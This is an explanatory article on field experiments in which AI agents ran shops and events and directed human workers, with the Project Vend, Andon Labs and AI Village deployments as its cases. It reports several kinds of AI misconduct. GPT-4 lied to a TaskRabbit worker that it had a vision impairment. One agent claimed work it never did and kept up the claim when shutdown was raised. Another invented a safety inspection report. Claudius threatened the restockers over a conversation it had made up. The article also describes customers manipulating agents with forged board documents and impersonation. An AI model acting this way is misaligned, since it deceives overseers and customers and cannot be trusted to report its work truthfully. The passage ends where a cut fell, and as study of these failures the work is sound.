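# Field experiments in which AI agents directed human workers and volunteers

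## What does it mean for an AI agent to direct people, and how was it tested?

An AI agent that runs a shop needs people to do the physical work, such as carrying drinks to the fridge. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, let one of them manage a small store in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* quotes part of the model's written instructions, which called it a "digital agent" and explained that people at a partner firm, Andon Labs, would restock or inspect the store's machine for an hourly fee. The model had to email them to get the machine restocked.

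Since then, several groups have put language models in charge of shops, a café, public events and the hiring of staff. The models had money, email accounts and in some cases a phone, but no bodies, so people did all the physical work. In this setting, directing people means that the model works out what needs doing, asks someone to do it and has to handle the response, which may be a refusal, a question or no reply at all.

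### How an agent acts and what it forgets

A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, chooses its own next step and acts through tools such as email, web search or a payment card. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this loop in one long-running project. Software sends the model a prompt describing its situation and the available tools. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or sending a message to a group chat. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. An agent that has asked a volunteer to set up chairs can find out whether the chairs are there only if a later prompt includes that information.

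A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Running a shop for a month produces more text than fits, so Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent tools for keeping notes on balances and expected cash flow. In the project that Binksmith describes, the software prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what it needs to keep. The agent then starts a new session with those notes, and shortens them when they grow too long. Anything it leaves out is lost unless it later searches the project's history. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that leaves its Twitter account out of its notes and never tweets again. An agent that directs people could forget an agreed price or a promised day off in the same way.

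Scaffolding is the set of prompts, tools, notes and procedures that let a model work for days or weeks. It makes the model itself harder to judge. Anthropic attributed many of its AI shopkeeper's mistakes to missing scaffolding and expected better tools to fix them. To find out how much their own scaffold held the agents back, Binksmith's team ran a second copy of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different scaffold for four months. They noticed no major difference, though they were going by observation and did not score the two copies.

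Models also hallucinate, which means they make something up and treat it as fact. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines this as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". In a chat window, the result is usually just a wrong answer, but an agent that directs people sends them to act on what it made up. Anthropic's shopkeeper for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a group of agents planning an event in a park relied on a list of 93 contacts that nobody had compiled. Notes make this worse because an agent that saves something it made up starts its next session from it.

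### The people at the other end

A person's prior tie to an agent, or lack of one, largely explains why they carry out its request.

Some of the people an agent directs work for its operators, who set up and supervise the deployment. Andon Labs' employees, for example, had agreed to restock Anthropic's shop before the agent wrote its first email. Their cooperation can show that the agent wrote a usable order, but it is little evidence that anyone else would take orders from it. Customers differ from staff because they mostly arrive with their own requests, and the agent needs little from them beyond payment and honest information.

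Volunteers are unpaid, but they have already decided to take part, often because they are curious about an event run by AI. A stranger who receives an email from an agent has made no such decision and loses nothing by deleting it. Help from strangers is therefore better evidence that an agent can persuade people than the same help from people who follow the project.

Paying people can give an agent more influence over them, but one-off contractors do a single task for a fee and can turn down the next. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this kind of work. An agent, usually one that a company or developer has connected, searches profiles by skill, place and price, posts a task and pays on completion. Contractors are free to hesitate, but an agent can keep pressing them. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents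 and earns nothing* reports that when a WIRED reporter wavered over a delivery job on the site, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him.

Employees have the most to lose by refusing an agent's instructions. In the cases so far, though, a human-run company has backed the agent. Observer reported that the two shop workers an agent hired in San Francisco are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. An employee who follows the agent's rota may be obeying the company rather than the agent, so a count that combined such workers with strangers who answered an email would mean very little.

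### Who ran the tests

Most of the evidence comes from two organisations. One is Andon Labs, which Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded in 2023 as Vectorview; Axel Backlund joined later and is also considered a co-founder, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Its main customers are AI developers who want to know how well their models work unsupervised. The company first built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and then moved to real ones. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, gives the company's aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in its directory entry, *Andon Labs*. The founders argue, as quoted in Observer, that such businesses are coming anyway and that someone should run them first under close monitoring.

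Within about a year, the firm had expanded from a fridge in an office to a shop and a café. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna, the agent at the shop, as effectively its chief executive, choosing the products and setting the prices.

The other organiser is AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks new AI capabilities and explains them to the public. In its AI Village, models from several developers work on shared goals, and anyone can watch. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed it as an outside observer. The Village began with four agents and has grown to more than 15, Binksmith writes, and it has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and email account. The agents talk in group chats, usually one for the strongest model from each leading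 developer and another for the rest. Staff set a new goal most weeks, and AI Digest keeps a public timeline of the goals. The Village costs around $10,000 a month.

From April to August 2025, any viewer could write to the Village's agents in their chat. Viewers used this to get the agents unstuck, send them on detours and occasionally play tricks on them. This matters for interpreting the Village's early results, including those of the park event in June 2025.

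OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a forerunner of these experiments. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model had no working browser of its own, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed, as the group's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later explained in *The TaskRabbit example*.

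Very little from 2024 qualifies. HackQuest's *Gaia Autonomous Hackathon* (2024) describes a programming contest that December in which three agents served as organiser, judge and payer of prizes, and participants submitted 41 projects. That account comes from the organisers' side, and judging entries falls short of telling people what to do. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency trade outlet, reports that an agent organised a graffiti challenge and paid a $500 prize from its own digital wallet, but the date is uncertain and the evidence is thin. That agent was also called Luna but is unrelated to the San Francisco shop. A likely reason for the gap is that the models were not capable enough. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that its then leading model, given suitable tools, completed none of a set of autonomy tasks in 100 trials, though it managed some of the steps. Those tasks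 involved servers and code, so they are only indirect evidence about work with people.

The deployments that followed fit in a short table.

| Start | Deployment | People the agents dealt with | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's office | Andon Labs staff, customers | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | AI Village, a group of agents with changing goals | Viewers, volunteers, strangers | Binksmith |
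| May 2025 | Village goal: write a story and hold an event for 100 people | Venues, volunteers, guests | AI Digest |
| November 2025 | Village goal: a popular daily puzzle game | Strangers, by email | AI Digest |
| 2026 | RentAHuman, a marketplace for one-off tasks | Contractors | JURIST |
| April 2026 | Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco | Applicants, contractors, employees, customers | Observer |
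| Spring 2026 | Andon Café in Stockholm | Employees, customers, officials | Observer |

### Four things to record

Comparing cases this different requires four facts about each: who found the people, whether they knew they were dealing with an AI, who paid or legally employed them, and what the operators did by hand. The TaskRabbit test shows how much these facts can matter.

GPT-4 picked the worker from a list on TaskRabbit, but ARC Evals' prompt had told it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. ARC Evals also supplied a login for the site, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. Disclosure means telling a person that the one writing, calling or hiring is an AI, and the worker received none. When he asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) stresses how much help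 the researchers gave the model, but concludes that this particular lie was the model's choice.

The researcher did all the browsing and also edited the model's reasoning. After the worker had opened the account, the model faced a CAPTCHA at the login page and planned to pass it to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that reasoning and wrote in that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. This hint led to the request that prompted the famous question about robots. OpenAI's summary of the exchange omits the hint, although the company did warn that it had cherry-picked its examples and that GPT-4 had proved ineffective at the wider task of surviving and gathering resources on its own.

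An intervention is an act by which the operators change the course of a deployment, such as a correction, a reminder or a job done for the agent. Binksmith puts the Village's current rate at one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, on top of the message that sets the goal. A count of interventions is hard to interpret without the reasons for them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple phone app and take it through Apple's review. They stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and only one was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had. They ask other experimenters to record when, why and how people step in.

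Their own survey of earlier tests overlooks some of the work people did. It lists the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only" and in Project Vend as "monitoring". These labels leave out the viewers who coached the Village agents in 2025 and the Andon Labs staff who filled Anthropic's shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler. Press accounts can be even less precise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described the premise of the office shop as a business that an agent would run with no human input, although the agent's instructions named the people who would do the physical work.

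### What a single run can establish

The natural measure of whether an agent can direct people is uptake, the share of the people asked who did what the agent asked. Organisers tend to publish the number who helped, which is easier to see than the number asked, but uptake depends on both. Twenty helpers are an excellent result if the agent approached 25 people and a poor one if it wrote to 2,000. High uptake also does not guarantee that the job gets done. The TaskRabbit worker did everything the model asked, including solving two CAPTCHAs, but the attempt failed because the second one timed out before the model could enter his answer.

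Nobody in these deployments sent the same request to similar people under a human name, so even an accurate uptake figure can't show whether the AI put people off or its novelty drew them in. Kapoor and colleagues call long, messy, real-world tests like these open-world evaluations. They concede that each typically has a sample size of one and that another run of the same agent might turn out quite differently. They defend the method as an early warning, because one success shows that something can be done, even if it reveals little about how often. That seems right, and it means the case studies can show that an agent got a person to do something but can't establish a rate.

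The accounts also come mostly from the people who ran the tests. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, Andon Labs sells evaluations of AI agents, and one of Kapoor's co-authors works at AI Digest, whose Village is in their survey. Backlund told Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the systems are, and that his company wants to show this capability. To their credit, both Anthropic and Andon Labs have published many embarrassing failures. A language model writes the summaries on the Village's timeline, and AI Digest labels them as possibly inaccurate. The best remedy so far is AI Digest's release of more than a year of the agents' transcripts to researchers, who can check the summaries against them.

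## Could an AI shopkeeper work through the people who stocked its shelves?

The people who stocked the shop in Project Vend were unusually easy for its agent to direct because they worked for Andon Labs, the company that had built the agent's software. An agent that could not get them to fill a fridge would be unlikely to succeed with strangers.

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and ran it on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to The Decoder, the company's chart of the shop's net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, so the first phase lasted about five weeks.

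### The terms of the arrangement

In the prompt, Claudius was the owner of a vending machine and had to earn a profit. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included the addresses of the machine and the storeroom and advice on quantities: about ten of a product fitted in a slot and about 30 in storage. Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. Anthropic let it sell more than snacks and drinks.

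Andon Labs charged Claudius an hourly fee for restocking and inspections but nothing for questions, so the cheapest way for Claudius to learn about its fridge was to ask someone. None of the tools Anthropic lists let it look inside. The cost of the human work behind each sale is unknown because the published prompt has a placeholder for the hourly fee and Anthropic does not report how many hours Claudius bought.

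### One order, from request to shelf

Anthropic's description of the tools shows roughly how an order travelled in the first phase:

1. An Anthropic employee asked for a product on Slack, a workplace chat service.
2. Claudius searched the web for a company that sold it.
3. Claudius wrote an email to order the goods from a wholesaler. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it.
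4. Claudius asked Andon Labs, this time under the company's own name, to restock the shop.
5. An Andon Labs employee brought the goods on one of the company's periodic visits and put them out.
6. Claudius set the price in the checkout system, and the customer took the item and paid. If something was late or wrong, customers could tell Claudius on Slack.

Andon Labs thus acted as both supplier and labourer, although Claudius's prompt described a wholesale market and a separate labour service. The web search was real, so Claudius deserves credit for the suppliers it found, but it never had to get one of them to open an account, accept a small order or answer an email from an AI. Andon Labs' staff did whatever real buying took place.

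### Cubes, citrus and a missed $85

Claudius handled some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. After another employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack to take them. It also kept track of its stock and ordered more when products ran low. Anthropic does not mention the restockers ever refusing a request or failing to understand one. This is a modest success at directing people, though Anthropic does not say how many requests the restockers received.

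The business still lost money. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then bought a large number and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. It also missed a chance to make about $85, minus delivery, when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

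Claudius increased a price because of high demand only once, when it raised Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Customers also talked it into giving discounts and free goods.

The shop took payment through Venmo, a payment app, but Claudius directed customers to an account that did not exist. Anyone who followed the instructions exactly would have failed to pay. This error wasted the effort of people who were cooperating, whereas most of the others cost the shop money.

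Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. It suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too quick to grant requests. The company still thought that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could fix many of the failures. The first phase gives only weak support for that forecast. The people taking instructions were also running the experiment, and Claudius's one serious dispute with them was over an event that had never happened. The phase therefore did little to test whether Claudius could manage people who are late, unwilling or mistaken, which takes up much of a middle manager's time.

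### The restocker who did not exist

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, which had no such employee. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

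By the next morning, Claudius was writing as if it were human. It told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic security told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled staff, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

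Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or exactly how it ended. The company admits that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For instance, it had told Claudius that its messages were sent by email when they went through Slack. This mismatch may have contributed, but nobody tested that.

The working relationship failed when Claudius threatened to replace the people who restocked its fridge, even though they had the facts right. Claudius could not have carried out the threat because it had no means of emailing another firm. An agent with a working email account and a budget could have dropped a reliable contractor over a conversation it had made up. Anthropic worried that such behaviour could distress an agent's customers and coworkers, and that many agents built on similar models might go wrong for the same reasons.

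### What Andon Labs still did by hand that summer

After the first phase, Andon Labs improved Claudius's tools and installed more machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of several AI companies and related firms. Together, they had used six language models, served more than 500 people and made more than $14,000 in sales. The report's examples are anonymous, so they show how Andon Labs generally works but can't be used as a record of Anthropic's shop.

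The agents made the business decisions, and Andon Labs helped with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked. Its staff also made the final purchases, handled refunds and reviewed at least some outgoing emails. When one customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms, the agent drafted a letter to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped the letter.

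Supervision took up more of the staff's time. They could still read almost every customer conversation, and they used other language models to search the rest of the agents' output for misbehaviour. Each agent received a scheduled message every day with an instruction to reflect on its goals. The agents could also write private notes. Andon Labs told the agents that nobody else could see these notes, but it monitored them.

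When an agent promised too much, Andon Labs employees or well-meaning customers reminded it that it was supposed to make a profit. Andon Labs found that these reminders helped. After one agent had offered everything it sold for $1 an item, a question about the finances led it to ask the company for guidance, and it eventually cancelled the orders. Even with this regular help, none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

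The same report contains a rare record of what an agent did when the people it depended on didn't answer. Customers were asking for refunds, and the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, logged more than 30 minutes without a response from Andon Labs' staff. It then filled its reasoning with capital letters and talk of a "nuclear" payment apocalypse that was destroying its empire, and it created many useless notes and tasks. A human manager would probably have told the customers to expect their money the next day.

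Agents also gave false accounts of which work they did and which work people did. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, told Axel Backlund of Andon Labs that it filled Amazon shopping carts itself and left only the final click to a person, though it had no tool for filling carts. When he pressed for details, the agent gave a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. Backlund then raised the possibility of shutting the agent down, and it offered to stop filling carts in advance but still did not admit that it had never filled any.

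Another AI agent later invented colleagues like Sarah. Lukas Petersson asked an agent running on a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, who on its team made sure that prices were fair. It described a four-person pricing team and, when he asked for names, gave him four, even though it had just written in its reasoning that it had no actual names. Petersson's question invited the answer by assuming that a team existed. Still, the case makes it harder to dismiss invented colleagues as a quirk of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

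### Records, reminders and a checklist

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The company had kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so the two phases were not sharply separated.

Much of the new scaffolding dealt with faults from the spring. Claudius received a customer relationship management system, a database of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Its stock list now always showed what it had paid for each item, to make sales below cost less likely. Claudius could also open websites in a browser to compare suppliers and check delivery times, set itself reminders, and create payment links to collect a customer's money before placing an order. Anthropic withheld a way to pay so that Claudius always had to check with a person before buying anything.

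One of the most effective changes was instructing Claudius to research prices and delivery times before replying to a product request. In the first phase, it had tended to answer at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but the figures were more realistic. Anthropic compares this procedure approvingly to bureaucracy, because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned. The change presumably also helped the people who had to meet the delivery dates Claudius promised.

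A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. It designed and ordered the items, and many sold at a decent profit. Its best-selling custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by Andon Labs' purchase of a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from cubes with logos.

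The business, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", gained a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thanks Andon Labs for stocking its fridges and shelves, and two other people for doing the same in their own offices, presumably in New York and London.

Across all the sites, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. That is a clear improvement on the spring, but its cause is uncertain because Anthropic had changed the models, tools and prompts during the same months, and its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The company acknowledged that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. It does not state in its report whether the profits account for the hours people spent delivering goods and filling shelves.

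### An AI chief executive that usually said yes

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. The Decoder describes an Anthropic diagram with this AI chief executive at the top, communicating through Slack with Claudius, Clothius and the human staff, and Andon Labs as the logistics partner. Seymour Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. In effect, Anthropic was trying to automate the reminders about profit that people had been giving the agents.

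In a message that Anthropic reproduces, Seymour Cash praised Claudius for revenue of $408.75, which it put at 208% of target. It told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and ruled out profit margins below 50%. It then reported that the business had earned $2,649.20 towards a quarterly goal of $15,000, leaving a gap of $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80, so Seymour Cash had understated it by $63.55, an error a spreadsheet would have avoided. An error that small would hardly change a decision, but tracking targets was a central part of Seymour Cash's job.

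Seymour Cash was less strict than its messages sounded. Claudius often asked it for permission to treat a customer leniently. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Some of those customers may well have deserved a refund, so the approval rate alone does not prove that Seymour Cash was careless.

The other figures are mixed. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up revenue entirely. Anthropic does not publish the sums involved, so readers cannot work out whether the shop gained or lost overall. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

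Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the same blind spots. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", though stricter prompts eventually stopped this. A human manager can correct an employee partly because the two make different mistakes, and much of that benefit is lost when the manager is a second copy of the same model.

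### Outside the office, and since

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic moved the experiment to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a first-person account in Hebrew by the reporter who looked after the machine, describes it as a cabinet with a fridge and a touchscreen. It had no sensors or locks, only an improvised security camera overhead. The reporter received the deliveries, filled the machine and recorded what was in it, so the agent's knowledge of its stock depended on her records.

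At first, humans had to approve purchases. Later the agent could spend up to $80 at a time on its own, out of a starting budget of $1,000. It lost more than $1,000 over the three-week test, during which journalists persuaded it to give away nearly everything. The loss had little to do with relying on the reporter to load the crisps, drinks and odder purchases.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a third report on its own shop. The latest news comes from Lichtenberg's report from a June 2026 conference, where Petersson told *Fortune* that after six months the office machine was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring". He also doubted that humans could now do much better, but gave no figures. His company's safety report, which came out more than five months after the shop's first recorded trading, had found no meaningful profit at any of its seven machines, so the office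 machine seems to have taken longer than six months to do that well.

The same article describes a newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, that had trouble with a simpler job. About 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters asked it to buy supplies for people attending a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said that such agents are very good at a single task but become overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once. A false record is especially harmful to an agent that works through people, because the agent has no reason to send anyone for an item it has already recorded as bought.

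### What people still had to do

Claudius tried at least once to add to its human staff. When an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and it replied that its chief executive would have to approve the idea anyway. Andon Labs later let a different agent choose staff for Andon Market, its San Francisco shop.

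People also had to step in on more urgent matters. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future onion purchase until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a vote on the AI chief executive's name, Claudius announced that a staff member had won the job itself. The project's overseers intervened and gave the post to Seymour Cash, as they had planned.

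Anthropic reported at the end of 2025 that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, and got the agents out of situations that customers had talked them into.

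## Why could customers talk the AI shopkeeper round?

Claudius was supposed to run Anthropic's shop, but customers often got it to change a price or a policy by messaging it on Slack with a plausible story, or sometimes just a request. They once convinced it that someone else was in charge.

### Discounts for nearly everyone

Anthropic reported that in the first phase, customers talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes. Many other people then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

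Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them pointed out that employees made up "99% of your customers", which meant the discount was a price cut for almost everyone. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

People could also trick Claudius by falsely claiming that it had already promised a discount. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's model stress-testing group, the Frontier Red Team, said that a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius this way. Such scams were common early on, so Anthropic and Andon Labs added Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, to stop them. The two agents were meant to negotiate a price with each other before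 Claudius made the customer an offer.

### A vote, an onion contract and a shoplifting report

Staff also talked Claudius round during the vote on the chief executive's name. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius took Mihir himself to be the new chief executive. The colleague's claim explains the dubious count, but confusing a vote on a name with an election was largely Claudius's own mistake.

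Customers could persuade the agents without lying to them. A product engineer, for example, asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was then above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop. Each ten cents above $0.65 would have cost the shop $40. After an employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

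Claudius offered a security job at $10 an hour based on a single unconfirmed report of shoplifting. It had first wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were.

Staff talked the agents out of the onion contract and the security job about as easily as they had talked them into both. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Seymour Cash looked up the onion law before cancelling the contract. Honest corrections and tricks both reached the agents as confident messages from employees, so the outcome could depend on who wrote last.

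### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes similar trouble with its office machines. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold everything for $1 in what it called a "Happy Hour". The offer included special orders, so when a customer asked about a Tesla Cybertruck, the agent added one to the bill for $1.

Another customer saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A third customer, whom the report calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these $50 credits for $1,000. The agent misread this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have done no harm. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After $13 of Happy Hour orders, he had $48,987 left to spend and had put in no money of his own.

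Before cancelling the orders, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and put the cost of the goods it had sold at about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash.

Throughout the sale, the agent began its messages with scores for the customer's trust and business value because a customer had asked it to. Ben received ten out of ten for both. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed to focus far more on these scores than on profit. The scores may have given Sonnet 4 a second goal that competed with making a profit. Anthropic's staff had also persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off, but that was harmless. Another agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

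In a different case, customers exploited a flaw in the software. Slack showed the agents only people's names, so two users with the same name looked alike. Some people copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order was placed because a person still had to make the final purchase. Andon Labs does not name the model involved.

The agents also misled people, including about safety. Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had no such file and could not send email. It still gave him a made-up link and a summary that reported no fire hazards and compliant systems, and told him it had emailed him the document.

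Andon Labs warns that deception can be hard to tell from hallucination or forgetfulness. But here the agent had written that it didn't have the document before it described the contents, so an innocent mistake is hard to believe. Inventing an inspection report is also more dangerous than selling a tungsten cube cheaply, because someone might skip a real inspection as a result.

### Free snacks in the newsroom

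Anthropic moved the experiment to *The Wall Street Journal* because its own employees were trying to trick Claudius less often. The newspaper's reporters tested the set-ups from both phases in an office Anthropic did not control. Seymour Cash later joined Claudius as chief executive.

Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius at first told one journalist it would not order PlayStation 5 consoles "under any conditions". It became easier to persuade after the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded it over 140 back-and-forth messages to announce an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything in the machine would be free.

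Another staff member used a simpler argument to convince Claudius that charging for goods broke the newspaper's policy. Prices soon dropped to zero. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that other journalists talked it into ordering wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had ruled out, which it bought for "marketing purposes". The console costs several times the $80 that Claudius could eventually spend without approval, so a person presumably approved that purchase.

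Seymour Cash stopped the free promotion and waited for sales. Long then returned with forged documents in which "the board" suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit vending. Wilkins writes that Seymour Cash resisted somewhat before giving in, but The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. In either version, everything became free again and the test more or less ended.

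Adding a chief executive had therefore protected the shop only temporarily. Seymour Cash could overrule Claudius, but it apparently had no better way of checking whether a board had met. The forgery also attacked Seymour Cash's authority directly, so a customer who could fool one agent needed only one more document to remove the other. Graham still described the test as "enormous progress" and predicted that a model like Claudius would one day make its owner a lot of money.

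### Was training for helpfulness to blame?

After the second phase, Anthropic still suspected that many of these failures came from training its models to be helpful. On this view, Claudius made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs similarly found all its own agents very sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with people and please them.

Ben's credit deal is good evidence that customers could talk the agent round because it was eager to please them. He stated his terms openly and corrected the agent's arithmetic in his own favour. The agent did not need to check his identity or remember an old promise to see that $50,000 for $1,000 was a bad deal. The same eagerness could explain why agents deceived people, since Andon Labs found that nearly every case of deception involved making something up to please a customer.

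Claudius did refuse some requests. It turned down orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances. Developers train models to decline such requests, and probably spend much less effort training them to protect a shop's profit margins. Anthropic found that better prompts could partly make up for this by reducing unwise discounts. Helpfulness therefore seems to be a default that a shop owner has to override, rather than a fixed trait.

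Poor judgement also contributed. Andon Labs took the $1 Cybertruck as a sign that the agent lacked general reasoning and intuition as well as a commitment to profit. Even a shopkeeper eager to please a customer would know that the shop couldn't supply a truck for a dollar.

One rival explanation is that the agents had no way to verify what people told them. This fits the MacBook case best, because even a very strict agent cannot tell two people apart if its software shows the same name for both. The remedy there is a reliable way to identify users. The lack of verification also helps explain the newsroom forgery and the false claim about company policy.

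In other cases, the agents could have checked what they were told but did not. Claudius could have searched the web for rules on onion contracts. During the vote, it could have asked the people who had supposedly backed "Big Dawg". Even the fake Andon Labs employee's request, which involved $5 laptops, was odd enough to justify a second question. Better access to facts would not have helped in these cases, because the agent accepted the first answer it received.

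Poor memory is the other competing explanation. It could explain why the discount codes came back within days of Claudius abolishing them. It would also make the $200 trick easier, because an agent that cannot find a record of its promises has to rely on the customer's version. Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial challenges in the first phase. The Decoder suggests that very long chat histories in the newsroom may have overloaded the context window and stopped Claudius from following its own rules.

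*Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper on Andon Labs' simulated business, gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Its agents also failed over long runs, but the failures were not directly related to a full context window. They typically began when an agent misread its situation, such as believing an order had arrived early, and then went off on a tangent or gave up. The simulation tested whether agents could keep a business going, so it can't rule out that 140 messages from a determined reporter had a different effect, though Ben needed only a couple.

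Helpfulness therefore seems to best explain the giveaways, and the lack of verification seems to best explain the impersonation. Memory probably matters most when an agent repeats a mistake it has already agreed to stop making. These judgements rest on anecdotes, because nobody ran the same shop with only one of the three factors changed. Every agent whose model Andon Labs names ran on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, which both train their models to assist people, so there was no shopkeeper without that training for comparison.

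### Tougher agents in simulation

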